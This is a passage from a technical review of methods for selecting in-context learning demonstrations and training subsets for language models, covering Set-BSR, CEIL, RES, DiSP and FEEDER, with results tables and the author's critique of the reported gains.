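Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that submodularity guarantees greedy selection a minimum share of the best possible coverage. Suppose the best set of k examples has coverage OPT. Adding all k of them to the current set would close the gap between its coverage and OPT, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap alone. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is always below 37%. Greedy selection therefore reaches at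 least 63% of the best possible coverage, provided that no coverage values are negative. This guarantee applies only to coverage, not to whether the model will answer correctly.

The procedure always fills all k places, usually eight, rather than looking for a minimal set. If no example can increase coverage, it starts a new cover and continues until the places are full. A query that two examples could cover still gets eight, and some of them may be redundant.

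Set-BSR also doesn't account for the model's existing knowledge. In the shop, it would select an example to match a junk message, although the model handles junk correctly without one. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* comes closer to testing whether an example is necessary, because its method favours topics that the query requires and that the model has little knowledge of. *UCS* (2026) instead estimates coverage of clusters of examples.

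### Results on semantic parsing

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models on six semantic parsing datasets, where the model turns a request or question into a program or other formal expression. These are average scores with eight demonstrations. BM25 ranks examples by the words they share with the query, BSR is the token-matching score without set selection, and CEIL is a trained retriever.

| Selection method | GPT-Neo 2.7B, % | GPT-3.5-turbo, % | Codex, % |
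|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.5 | 13.0 | 20.7 |
| Embedding similarity | 28.8 | 44.9 | 53.4 |
| BM25 | 31.2 | 50.3 | 60.9 |
| CEIL | 38.1 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| BSR, examples ranked separately | 34.1 | 52.7 | 61.2 |
| Set-BSR | 35.8 | 60.1 | 70.3 |

The best-known result is a gain of 16.9 percentage points over embedding similarity with Codex, OpenAI's code model of the time. Only about half of that gain came from choosing the examples as a set. The other 7.8 points came from matching tokens instead of whole sentences. All the models tested are now old, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current models.

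Set selection helped most when the test queries combined elements that rarely appeared together in the pool. One dataset had calendar requests that also involved the company's organisation chart, like the one about Jim, and its pool contained only 32 such examples. Codex scored 11.9% with embedding similarity, 31.5% with BSR and 61.2% with Set-BSR.

The choice of aspects also matters. When Gupta and colleagues applied set coverage to BM25, Codex's average fell from 60.9% to 56.4% with single words as the aspects, but rose from 59.1% to 64.5% with phrases of up to four words. Single words are probably too small, since a set can cover every word in a query without showing how the words fit together.

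Set coverage did not help on simpler tasks. On GSM8K, Codex scored 68.1% with BSR and 67.4% with Set-BSR. On the film reviews in SST-2, GPT-Neo scored 90.9% with BSR, 86.9% with random examples and 61.5% with Set-BSR. Gupta and colleagues note that the method can give up the relevance of individual examples to cover every aspect of a query. Many aspects of a film review have nothing to do with sentiment.

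### Scoring a whole set with CEIL

CEIL, which Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, scores sets with a determinantal point process. This is a probability model that makes a set less likely if its members resemble one another. The score of a set S is:

```
score(S) = (1/λ) · (sum of r_i over i in S) + log det(L_S)
```

Here r_i is the relevance of example i to the query, and L_S is the matrix of similarities between the examples in S. For two examples with unit-length embeddings and similarity s, the determinant of L_S is 1 − s². Identical examples have s = 1, so the determinant is zero and the pair's score is minus infinity.

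Suppose A, B and C from the calendar example have relevances of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.75. The similarity is 0.95 between A and B, and 0.5 between B and C. With λ at 0.1, {A, B} scores 18.2 for relevance minus 2.3 for similarity, or 15.9, and {B, C} scores 16.7 − 0.3 = 16.4, so CEIL ranks the more varied pair higher. With λ at 0.05, relevance counts twice as much, and {A, B} ranks higher.

CEIL learns its embeddings from how well the language model answers with different sets of examples. For each training input, Ye, Wu and colleagues drew 50 sets of 16 examples, mostly from the nearest 100, and recorded the probability that the model gave the correct answer with each set. They then trained the retriever to give higher scores to the sets that made the correct answer more likely. With up to 44,000 training inputs per dataset, measuring these probabilities takes up to 2.2 million model calls. Training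 starts from EPR, an earlier retriever that learns to find good single examples.

On GPT-Neo, CEIL averaged 56.8% over 12 datasets, compared with 53.4% for EPR and 45.7% for ordinary similarity. Most of this gain seems to come from the training, because similar set scoring with untrained embeddings averaged 45.4%. In a separate test on six datasets, picking the nearest examples with CEIL's trained embeddings was on average only 0.4 points worse than scoring whole sets.

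Training also made short prompts more effective. On most tasks, four examples chosen by CEIL worked better than 32 chosen by EPR, and one CEIL example worked better than 32 chosen by ordinary similarity. With only one example there is no redundancy to avoid, so the second result must come from better relevance scores. These comparisons do not show that all four examples were necessary.

### Explaining the query with a few examples

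Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara (2026), in *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset*, tested a more geometric idea of sufficiency. If the query's embedding represents what the model needs, a good set of examples should be able to reconstruct it. They look for k examples, with embeddings x_i and weights α_i, that minimise:

```
‖ q − sum of α_i · x_i ‖
```

The chosen examples act as a sparse basis for the query q, a small set of vectors that add up to approximately q. Finding the best set is too hard in general, so Residual Explanation Search (RES) picks one example at a time. It chooses the example most aligned with the query, subtracts the part of the query that this example accounts for, and searches again with the remainder.

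Suppose each embedding had two numbers, roughly for "booking with Jim" and "involving a manager". The query is (0.96, 0.28), A is (0.995, −0.1), B is (1, 0) and C is (0.6, 0.8). The similarities of A, B and C to the query are 0.93, 0.96 and 0.80 respectively, so similarity retrieval picks B and A. RES also starts with B, but subtracting 0.96 times B from the query leaves (0, 0.28). C's alignment with this remainder is 0.22 and A's is −0.03, so RES picks C next. RES uses the weights only in the search, because a prompt can only include whole examples.

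Li and colleagues compared RES with other retrievers on eight open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five demonstrations. The seven tasks included QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and two sets of maths problems, AQUA and MathQA. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the zero-shot score, in percentage points. The last column is the mean over all seven tasks.

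| Method | AQUA | MathQA | QNLI | SST-2 | SST-5 | SUBJ | StrategyQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.1 | +2.7 | +5.5 | +3.4 | −1.1 | +7.5 | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| BM25 | +7.0 | +11.7 | +6.5 | +5.4 | +2.2 | +21.0 | −1.8 | +7.4 |
| Similarity | +7.6 | +11.2 | +6.3 | +6.0 | +3.7 | +23.6 | −1.2 | +8.2 |
| MMR | +5.6 | +4.6 | +5.5 | +5.6 | +3.1 | +16.5 | −1.8 | +5.6 |
| RES | +4.8 | +4.8 | +5.6 | +6.1 | +3.2 | +17.3 | −1.9 | +5.7 |

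They conclude that no single property of a set predicts success on every task. RES beat MMR in 34 of the 56 pairs of model and task, most clearly on the two sentiment tasks. They take this as a sign that reconstruction captures something pairwise difference misses, but I think the evidence is weak. The mean difference was only 0.1 points, and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. Plain similarity did better than either method, and RES beat it in only 16 of the 56 pairs.

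Redundancy may even have helped on the maths tasks. Many MathQA problems are near-copies of others with different numbers, so the nearest examples may show the exact method several times. On StrategyQA, by contrast, the nearest examples can leave out a fact needed for the answer. For the question of whether the ship that recovered Apollo 13 was named after a Second World War battle, similarity retrieval found examples about Apollo missions and the moon, but none identified the ship.

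Li and colleagues also measured how well the chosen examples could reconstruct each question together with its answer and reasoning. On MathQA, similarity, MMR and RES all scored between 0.90 and 0.92 out of 1, yet similarity raised accuracy more than twice as much as the other two. Scores were much lower on StrategyQA, at about 0.35. The measure may therefore help identify tasks that suit retrieval, but it did not show which retriever would work best.

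### Demonstrations for agents

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests set coverage on agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. It uses AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email, shopping and payments. The pool of demonstrations contains 141 complete records of GPT-4o solving other tasks, all checked by automatic tests.

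| Demonstrations | Tasks completed, % | All three variants completed, % | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One, fixed and written by hand | 50.6 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One, random | 58.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One, by embedding similarity | 64.0 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| Two, by BSR, ranked separately | 64.9 | 50.0 | 12.2 |
| Two, by Set-BSR | 65.8 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

A single relevant demonstration gave GPT-4o most of the benefit. Choosing two demonstrations as a set instead of ranking them separately added 0.9 points, or between one and two of the 168 tasks. It also let the agent complete all three versions of a task in two more of the 56 groups (second column). Both differences are too small to establish that set selection was better.

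The second demonstration also increased the average cost per task by 40%, because the agent rereads the whole prompt at every step. Short excerpts chosen to match the agent's latest reasoning added very little cost and generally helped, though less than complete records did.

### How retrieval differs from pre-selection

In the shop, a fixed prompt needs two examples, such as {a, b}, while any single message needs at most one. With 50 codes that the model couldn't guess and one code per example, a fixed prompt would need at least 50 examples, while a retriever would need only one per query. The pool would still have to include examples of all 50 codes.

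Unlike a fixed prompt, a retriever's pool must therefore contain, for each query, a sufficient set of at most k examples that the retriever can find. FEEDER's sufficiency claim does not establish this because it concerns a single prompt containing its whole subset.

The costs also fall at different times. The table uses the pool sizes and estimates given earlier for FEEDER, LENS and BRIDGE.

| Method | Language model calls before the first query | Search for each query |
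|---|---|---|
| Similarity, MMR, Set-BSR or RES | none | the whole pool |
| CEIL | up to 2.2 million, plus EPR's training | the whole pool, then sets from the nearest 100 |
| FEEDER, pool of 1,000 | 1,000 | the remaining examples |
| LENS, on SST-2 | about 450,000 | none |
| BRIDGE, two selections | about 5,000 | none |

The search is usually fast. Set-BSR took tens of milliseconds per query on most datasets, less than the language model took to answer, though it took more than a second on five datasets with long texts or large pools. Retrieval also makes the model process new demonstrations for every query, whereas it can process a fixed set once and reuse the result. FEEDER doesn't get this saving when a retriever chooses from its subset.

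Sufficiency is easier to check with pre-selection, because the model can be tested on the pool's examples, whose correct answers are known. A retriever has no correct answer for a new query, so it relies on similarity or coverage instead. None of the retrievers described here removes a chosen example to test whether it was necessary.

The main risk of shrinking the pool is that it may remove the only examples that would help with a rare query. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy with the nearest examples rose as they enlarged the pool from 1,000 to 70,000, while accuracy with random examples hardly changed. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025) tested the risk more directly in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* by comparing retrieval from the full pool with retrieval from a fixed set of 100 examples chosen to differ from one another. Their datasets included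 GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography that the model turns into database queries, and SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | GeoQuery, % | GSM8K, % | SQuAD, % | SST-2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full pool | 12.5 | 82.2 | 76.0 | 91.3 |
| Nearest, full pool | 62.8 | 82.0 | 73.5 | 94.1 |
| Nearest and varied, full pool | 71.1 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 92.8 |
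| Nearest, fixed 100 | 33.8 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 91.5 |

Of these four tasks, the smaller pool lowered accuracy only on the two where the nearest examples had worked better than random ones, by 29 points on GeoQuery and 2.6 on SST-2. Xiao and colleagues chose their 100 examples from embeddings alone, without running the model, so these results do not test FEEDER.

Pruning is more likely to remove every helpful example for a rare kind of query, because the pool contains fewer of them. Suppose pruning keeps a tenth of the pool without regard to which examples a kind of query needs. If 100 examples would help, the chance of losing them all is about 0.003%. If only three would help, the chance is 73%, and it is still 12.5% when pruning keeps half the pool. A kind of query that makes up 1% of the test set can lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a complete failure on it could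 go unnoticed in the average.

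## When a random example is enough

If a model would answer a query correctly with almost any examples, searching the pool for that query achieves nothing. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such queries are. Their method, DiSP, draws examples at random and uses small models to predict whether each draw will work.

### How DiSP sorts queries

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open models from 2024, on five classification tasks. Four are TREC, SST-2, SST-5 and AGNews, and the fifth is MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Every prompt contains one random example of each label, in random order. Training has four steps:

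1. Run the language model on each training query with 20 random prompts, and record how many produce the right answer.
2. Use this success rate to assign the query to one of four levels.
3. Train a router, a text classifier with 110 million parameters, to predict the level from the query alone.
4. Train a judge for each of the first three levels to predict whether a particular prompt will work for a particular query.

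When a new query arrives, the router assigns it a difficulty level, and that level's judge checks random prompts one at a time. DiSP uses the first prompt the judge accepts. If the judge rejects them all, DiSP uses a random prompt and attaches a warning. For queries in the hardest level, DiSP skips the judge and uses a random prompt with a warning.

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 random prompts on each test query to find its true level. The shares below are averages over the five tasks.

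| Level | Random prompts that work | Llama 3 8B, % of queries | Qwen2.5 7B, % of queries | Most prompts the judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% or more | 69.3 | 74.2 | 10 |
| Moderate | 30% to 75% | 8.7 | 7.3 | 20 |
| Brittle | 10% to 30% | 4.2 | 2.9 | 30 |
| Hard | under 10% | 17.8 | 15.5 | none |

The choice of examples therefore mattered most for queries in the two middle levels, which made up about 13% of queries on Llama and 10% on Qwen. The mix of levels varied a lot by task and also depended on the model. More than 90% of SST-2 queries were easy for both models, but only 44% of SST-5 queries were easy and around 40% were hard. On MNLI, 25.8% of queries were hard for Llama and only 9.9% for Qwen.

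The limits on the number of checks are based on how many random draws are likely to include a working prompt, which the judge must then recognise. If 30% of random prompts work, 20 draws will include a working one 99.9% of the time. If only 10% work, 30 draws will include one 96% of the time.

### What the levels say about sufficiency and necessity

The target set here is a single query, so any prompt that leads to the right answer is sufficient. An easy query has a huge number of sufficient prompts, and many of them have no examples in common, so no particular example in the pool is necessary for it.

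The model may still need an example even when a random one is enough. On the MNLI queries that the router labeled easy, Llama scored 82.1% with DiSP's prompts and 56.4% with no examples. On the easy SST-2 queries, it scored 95.7% and 95.0%, so most of those queries probably have an empty minimal set. The shop's fault reports are like the MNLI queries, because the model needs an example but any example marked R2 will do.

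The experiment also restricts the random draw to one example per label, so the prompt always shows every possible answer. A completely random draw from the shop's pool could leave out R2.

For a hard query, almost none of the prompts tried were sufficient, but other prompts might be. The results of Uprise, a trained retriever that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, are some evidence of this. With Llama on AGNews, 88.1% of queries were outside the hard level, but Uprise scored 90.7%, so it must have found examples that worked for some of the hard ones. Other hard queries may have doubtful labels, especially in SST-5, where readers could easily disagree about whether a review is "negative" or "very negative".

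In the middle levels, the trials are less informative about individual examples. Each new prompt replaces all the examples at once, so we can't tell from a success which ones helped. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of examples at the number of labels and did not remove any from the accepted prompts, so DiSP doesn't look for a minimal set.

### Accuracy and cost

These are mean accuracies over the five tasks. Uprise, Se² and SeDPO are all selectors that need training.

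| Demonstrations | Llama 3 8B, % | Qwen2.5 7B, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| Random, one per label | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| SeDPO | 71.5 | 78.4 |
| Se² | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| Uprise | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| BM25 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| DiSP | 77.6 | 82.9 |

Randomly chosen examples achieved about 60% of DiSP's gain over an empty prompt. On Llama, two of the three trained selectors did worse than random selection.

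DiSP's lead over BM25, the best of the other methods, is modest. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 150 queries per task, which would make the lead about 20 queries out of 750. The reported score of 89.4% for Qwen on AGNews also looks too high. In that test, 86.1% of queries were outside the hard level, and random prompts worked only 0.2% of the time on the hard ones, so even a perfect judge choosing from 30 random prompts per query should reach only about 87%.

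The router is not very accurate. In five of the ten model-task pairs, labeling every query easy would have been right more often. Many of its mistakes do little harm, because they only change which judge DiSP uses and how many prompts it checks. DiSP attached a warning to 2.2% of queries, and 88.3% of those were hard, but the warnings covered only about 12% of all hard queries.

Training and testing DiSP took an average of 6.8 minutes of GPU time per task, compared with 13.8 for Uprise, 115.4 for Se² and 157.6 for SeDPO. The comparison does not include BM25, which needs no training. DiSP makes 20 model calls per training query, 20 times as many as FEEDER's default search, and Wang and colleagues note that changing the pool or prompt format would usually require collecting the trials again. The judge for brittle queries uses the language model's internal states, so each check requires running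 the large model. This adds little to the total because few queries reach that judge.

### Random examples in long prompts

Random selection should work better as prompts get longer. Suppose one example in 20 would help with a given query. Four random examples will include a helpful one 19% of the time, and 64 will include one 96% of the time. But if only one example in 1,000 would help, 64 random examples will include a helpful one 6% of the time.

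*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compared random selection with four other methods on 18 datasets, using 64 examples per prompt with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The four methods were choosing similar examples, choosing varied examples, choosing difficult examples, and ordering examples from easy to difficult. They were significantly better than random selection in only 18 of 216 comparisons.

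Thirteen of those 18 were among the 60 comparisons on classification, where the tasks had many labels or long inputs. The other five were among 156 comparisons on translation, summarisation and reasoning, which is close to what chance would produce. With only three runs per setting for translation and summarisation, the test could have missed small gains. But even picking the best selection rule for each dataset after the fact raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score only from 0.574 to 0.586. Adding more examples, written by the model itself, helped more than selection and raised the score to 0.601.

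Other studies found the same trend, with exceptions for tasks with many labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) used Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' questions labeled with 77 types. BM25 selection beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Golchin and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples. Random selection roughly caught up with similarity-based selection on three of four datasets, but not on a version of TREC with 50 labels.

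Golchin and colleagues' mixed prompts on BBH also save computation, because the random examples can stay the same for every query. With 20 similar examples each, these prompts generally matched or beat the best other method, and they reduced computation by up to a factor of ten compared with choosing every example by similarity.

On reasoning tasks, careful selection can even hurt performance. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested long prompts of worked solutions on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, the examples most similar to the query did worse on average than the least similar ones. They argue that two problems can look alike and still need different methods. The near-copies in MathQA do share a method, which may be why similarity helped there.

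The order of the examples sometimes mattered more. When Chung and colleagues rearranged 16 geometry examples so that each led more smoothly to the next, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 81.2%. Rearranging 16 number theory examples in the same way made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Whether reasoning models need examples

Many recent models solve maths problems at least as well without examples as with them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with eight worked examples on GSM8K and the harder MATH. It tested seven ways of choosing the examples, including random selection, MMR and EXPLORA. For Qwen2.5 and other strong models of the time, none reliably beat a plain instruction to reason step by step. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.2 1B, still benefited from examples.

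Part of the earlier advantage of examples came from scoring errors. Common scoring programs took the last number in the output as the answer, so they marked some correct answers wrong when the model had no example of the expected format. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected this, the advantage disappeared on the strong models. Qwen2.5-72B also did about as well when they replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", which suggests that it made little use of the examples' content.

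Examples can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five such models, including versions of Qwen3 and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each query, they retrieved similar problems with long, high-quality solutions. On the competition problems in AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%.

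One cause was that the model copied steps from the example. In one case, the example and the query both involved arranging the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused a step that split the digits into two groups with equal sums, though the query was about divisibility by 22. Examples became useful when Wang, Liang and colleagues had the model first write down which techniques carried over, and then solve the problem without seeing the example. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%.

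Choosing the example more carefully does not reliably prevent the harm. Gao and colleagues tried seven selection methods with one example per prompt. On R1-Qwen-7B, all seven averaged lower than the empty prompt, and five were also worse than random selection. On R1-Llama-8B, six of the seven beat random selection, but only one beat the empty prompt, by 0.6 points.

Examples have smaller effects on larger models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas had worked better. Adding three examples changed its accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at low reasoning effort and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high effort. On the altered-world puzzles in *Absurd World* (2026), the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules.

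More examples sometimes help. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's geometry score stayed at about 65% or 66% with 16 to 64 examples, then rose to 73.1% with 128. When they gave every example the first example's solution, the model still scored 70.6% with 128, so much of the gain did not depend on the solutions matching the problems. On the detective stories, more examples raised GPT-5.2's score from 80.5% to 85.7% but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 76.0% to 72.7%. All of these changes are relative to 16 examples, not zero.

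The length of the examples may explain some of the disagreement. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised a base model's scores on MATH-500 (a base model is trained only to continue text). The paper uses no examples for harder problems, because examples can limit how long the model reasons.

Strong models still need examples for things they cannot guess, like the shop's codes. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% on a tool-calling benchmark because it did not produce calls in the required format. Three examples raised its score to 61.6%. On most of the other datasets, where format was not the obstacle, examples changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and three other frontier models by a few points at most. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether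 models could track positions in a graph of words. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1-Terra improved substantially when given examples and scored above 80% with 32 of them.

### Where the choice still matters

Selection makes the biggest difference when a task has many possible answers and each example covers only a few, as with the database queries in GeoQuery.

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared random and retrieved examples for detecting posts and search results that promote illegal goods and services, using Mistral-7B. When the model only had to separate illicit text from harmless text, retrieval helped most with eight examples or fewer, and its lead shrank from about 32 onwards. When the model had to choose among 12 illicit categories and a harmless one, retrieval kept a substantial lead at every prompt length they tested. The nearest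 examples probably often belong to the query's own category, whereas only about one in 13 random examples does.

They also tested whether whole groups of examples were necessary by leaving every example of one illicit category out of the prompt and measuring how well the model handled that category. For more than half of the 12 categories, performance fell by less than 6%. A model may, for instance, learn enough about illicit promotion from examples of gambling adverts to recognise adverts for weapons, though it would not learn which label to give them.

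A long random prompt also works only if the model can find the useful example in it. Wu and colleagues hid an exact copy of the query, with its answer, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-small kept nearly perfect accuracy, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell with the longest prompts.

An unlucky fixed set of examples can also be much worse than no examples. Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* that, on 200 AGNews articles, two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score from 0.525 to 0.866 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.907 to 0.635. They used a fixed set of examples for each prompt length and grouped the examples by label, so the drop may be due to the choice or order of examples rather than their number. Wu and colleagues found that grouping examples by label lowered accuracy in prompts with 32 or more examples, and that the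 model favoured whichever label came last.

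## Using the selected subset for fine-tuning

A pool of labelled examples can also serve as training data. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task, which changes its weights. If a small part of the pool works as well as the whole, fine-tuning on that part takes less computation. Jin and colleagues use FEEDER's subset for both in-context learning and fine-tuning, and their largest reported gains come from fine-tuning.

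### How data pruning chooses training examples

Data pruning and coreset methods usually rank examples by one of three kinds of score:

- **Gradient size** measures how strongly an example would push the weights in one training step. An example that the model already handles well has a small gradient.
- **Uncertainty** is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible labels.
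- **Coverage** measures how close every example in the pool is to one that the method keeps, so it favours a set that spreads over the data.

In the shop, the untuned model gave the correct label a probability of 0.1 for billing problems and faults and 0.9 for junk. With the usual training loss, the gradient on the correct label's raw score has a magnitude of 1 minus that probability, which is 0.9 for a, a2 and b but only 0.1 for c, the advertisement. Dropping c seems sensible, but a method that keeps the two examples with the largest gradients might choose a and a2 and leave out b, the fault code. Selecting for coverage would avoid this because b is unlike the other two.

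Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that it is better to keep hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce.

### Training examples and demonstrations work differently

A demonstration affects the answer through a single forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into an output. The model can look back at the demonstration and copy the code F7 from it. A training example acts through the weights θ, which each step changes by a small amount:

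```
new θ = θ − η · (average gradient of the examples in the batch)
```

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The example is no longer in the input when a query arrives, so the weights have to store whatever the model learned from it. Storing it usually takes many examples or many passes over the same ones.

An example that is unnecessary in a prompt can still affect what the model learns in training. Adding a2 to a prompt that already contains a changes no answers. But in a training set of a, a2, b and c, half of the examples are billing messages, and removing a2 reduces their share to a third.

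### FEEDER's alternating procedure

Jin and colleagues alternate between choosing the subset and training the model:

1. Freeze the model and run FEEDER's tree search to find a subset.
2. Fine-tune the model on that subset, with no demonstrations in the prompt.
3. Freeze the tuned model and search again.

The procedure can be repeated, but Jin and colleagues stop after the second search and test the tuned model with demonstrations from the new subset. For the baseline, they tune the model on the full training set and draw demonstrations from that same set.

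FEEDER describes fine-tuning on the selected subset as bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. A full version would choose the subset according to how well the model performs after training on it. FEEDER's search uses only the frozen model's answers to one-shot prompts, so it doesn't measure an example's value for training.

The second search probably has little effect. If the tuned model answers 95% of the training inputs correctly, whatever the prompt, both checks succeed for about 90% of pairs, and the search keeps the second example in each of those pairs by default. The new pool would then be close to a random half of the old one.

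### Results for GPT-2 and GPT-neo

The subset gave higher accuracy than the full set in 178 of 180 reported comparisons, which cover six classification tasks with GPT-neo and two sizes of GPT-2. The table also includes the untuned models' scores from the earlier experiments. GPT-2 here is the 774-million-parameter version.

| Model and task | Demonstrations | Untuned, full pool, % | Tuned on full set, % | Tuned on subset, % |
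|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SUBJ | 1 random | 42.5 | 67.8 | 93.0 |
| GPT-2, SUBJ | 10 random | 48.6 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| GPT-2, SUBJ | 5 similar | 86.2 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-neo, SST-2 | 10 similar | 84.1 | 81.5 | 93.6 |
| GPT-neo, FPB | 10 similar | 75.8 | 63.0 | 92.6 |
| GPT-neo, COLA | 10 similar | 59.3 | 76.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-neo, SST-5 | 10 similar | 33.7 | 69.5 | 82.6 |

GPT-2's gain on SUBJ was 25.2 points with one random demonstration and 1.3 points with ten. Nearly all of this difference comes from the baseline, which rose by 21 points.

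Jin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may use examples more effectively than prompting does, so a high-quality subset helps more. This could explain a larger gain, but it doesn't explain why training on the full set sometimes made the model worse. For example, GPT-neo lost 12.8 points on FPB after training on thousands of correctly labelled examples of the same task.

### Why the gains are hard to interpret

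Jin and colleagues give the batch size (32), the learning rate and the number of warm-up steps (100), but not the total number of steps or passes through the data, so we can't tell whether the two models in each comparison trained for the same number of steps. If both made the same number of passes, training on a half-size subset would take half as many updates and half the computation. If both got the same number of updates, the model trained on the subset would see each remaining example twice as often, and training would take just as long.

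Neither possibility explains a 25-point gain. Accuracy would rise this much only if the discarded examples were seriously harmful, which is unlikely in a standard dataset with mostly correct labels.

The baseline looks faulty on the easier tasks. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, scores well above 90% on SST-2 and SUBJ after ordinary fine-tuning on the full sets. The models tuned on FEEDER's subset reach about that level, but the models tuned on the full set do not. Training may have been unstable or damaged the model's ability to use demonstrations, since the training prompts contained none. On SUBJ, GPT-neo's baseline scored 93.7% with two similar demonstrations, 74.8% with five and 93.6% with ten. A well-trained classifier's accuracy should not depend so heavily on the number of demonstrations.

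On SST-5 and COLA, the subset's scores look too high. Strong fine-tuned classifiers have typically scored around 60% on SST-5, yet GPT-neo's reported score is 82.6%. Even its baseline score of 69.5% is unusually high. On COLA, GPT-neo's reported score is 93.5%, but linguistics students agreed with the official labels on about 86% of sentences when the dataset's creators tested them.

After full training, GPT-2's five-shot results on SUBJ are identical to GPT-neo's on FPB. Both models score 70.8%, 73.3% and 72.7% with the random, similarity and diversity selectors, with the same spreads, so at least one of the rows is probably a copying error.

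A separate test on COLA is better controlled. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-neo for a reported 1,000 or 2,000 batches and tested it without demonstrations, so the choice of demonstration pool could not affect the result. Accuracy rose and then fell as repeated searches shrank the training set. At 32 examples per batch, 1,000 batches are nearly four passes through COLA's 8,551 training sentences, or about seven and a half passes through half of them.

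None of these experiments includes a random subset of the same size as a control. Jin and colleagues tried that control only in prompts. A convincing test would train models on the full set, the FEEDER subset and several random subsets, using the same number of updates for each, and then give every model the same demonstrations.

### Choosing training data by its value in a prompt

More recent work has tested the same idea on larger models. *Data Whisperer* (2025) chooses data for task-specific fine-tuning by measuring how well an untuned model performs with several candidates in its prompt. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, study instruction tuning, which trains a model on many kinds of request and response, and score each candidate as a single demonstration.

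Their score starts from instruction-following difficulty, or IFD. PPL is perplexity, which is higher for worse predictions:

```
IFD(y | x)      = PPL(y | x) / PPL(y)
influence(a, b) = IFD of b without a − IFD of b with a in the prompt
```

Here x is an instruction and y is its response. A high IFD means the instruction does little to help the model predict the response. A candidate a has a positive influence on another example b if it makes b easier.

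Han and Huang measure each candidate's influence on related but varied examples and give more weight to the examples less similar to it. They then keep the highest-scoring candidates, skipping any that are too close to one already chosen.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were fine-tuned on 10% of two instruction datasets, and GPT-4.1-mini compared their answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset. A score of 1.2 means wins exceeded losses by 20% of the test prompts. NUGGETS is an earlier method that also tries each example as a demonstration.

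| Training data | Llama, Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral, Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama, WizardLM | Mistral, WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% by NUGGETS | 1.133 | 1.201 | 1.133 | 1.249 |
| 10% by difficulty (IFD) | 1.198 | 1.248 | 1.186 | 1.294 |
| 10% by influence | 1.215 | 1.261 | 1.169 | 1.308 |

Examples that worked well as demonstrations therefore also worked well for fine-tuning, but so did difficult examples. Selecting by influence beat selecting by difficulty in three of the four settings, by at most 0.017. The main comparison doesn't include a random 10% subset as a baseline, so some of the advantage over the full dataset may come from training on less data.

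The two scores rank different examples highest. The top tenth by difficulty and the top tenth by unweighted influence shared 10.1% of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% on WizardLM, compared with 10% expected by chance. Over the full datasets, the rankings had positive correlations of 0.39 and 0.26, although the abstract describes the correlation as negative. If the final training sets overlapped as little, then two mostly different subsets produced models of similar quality, and few of the examples in either could have been necessary.

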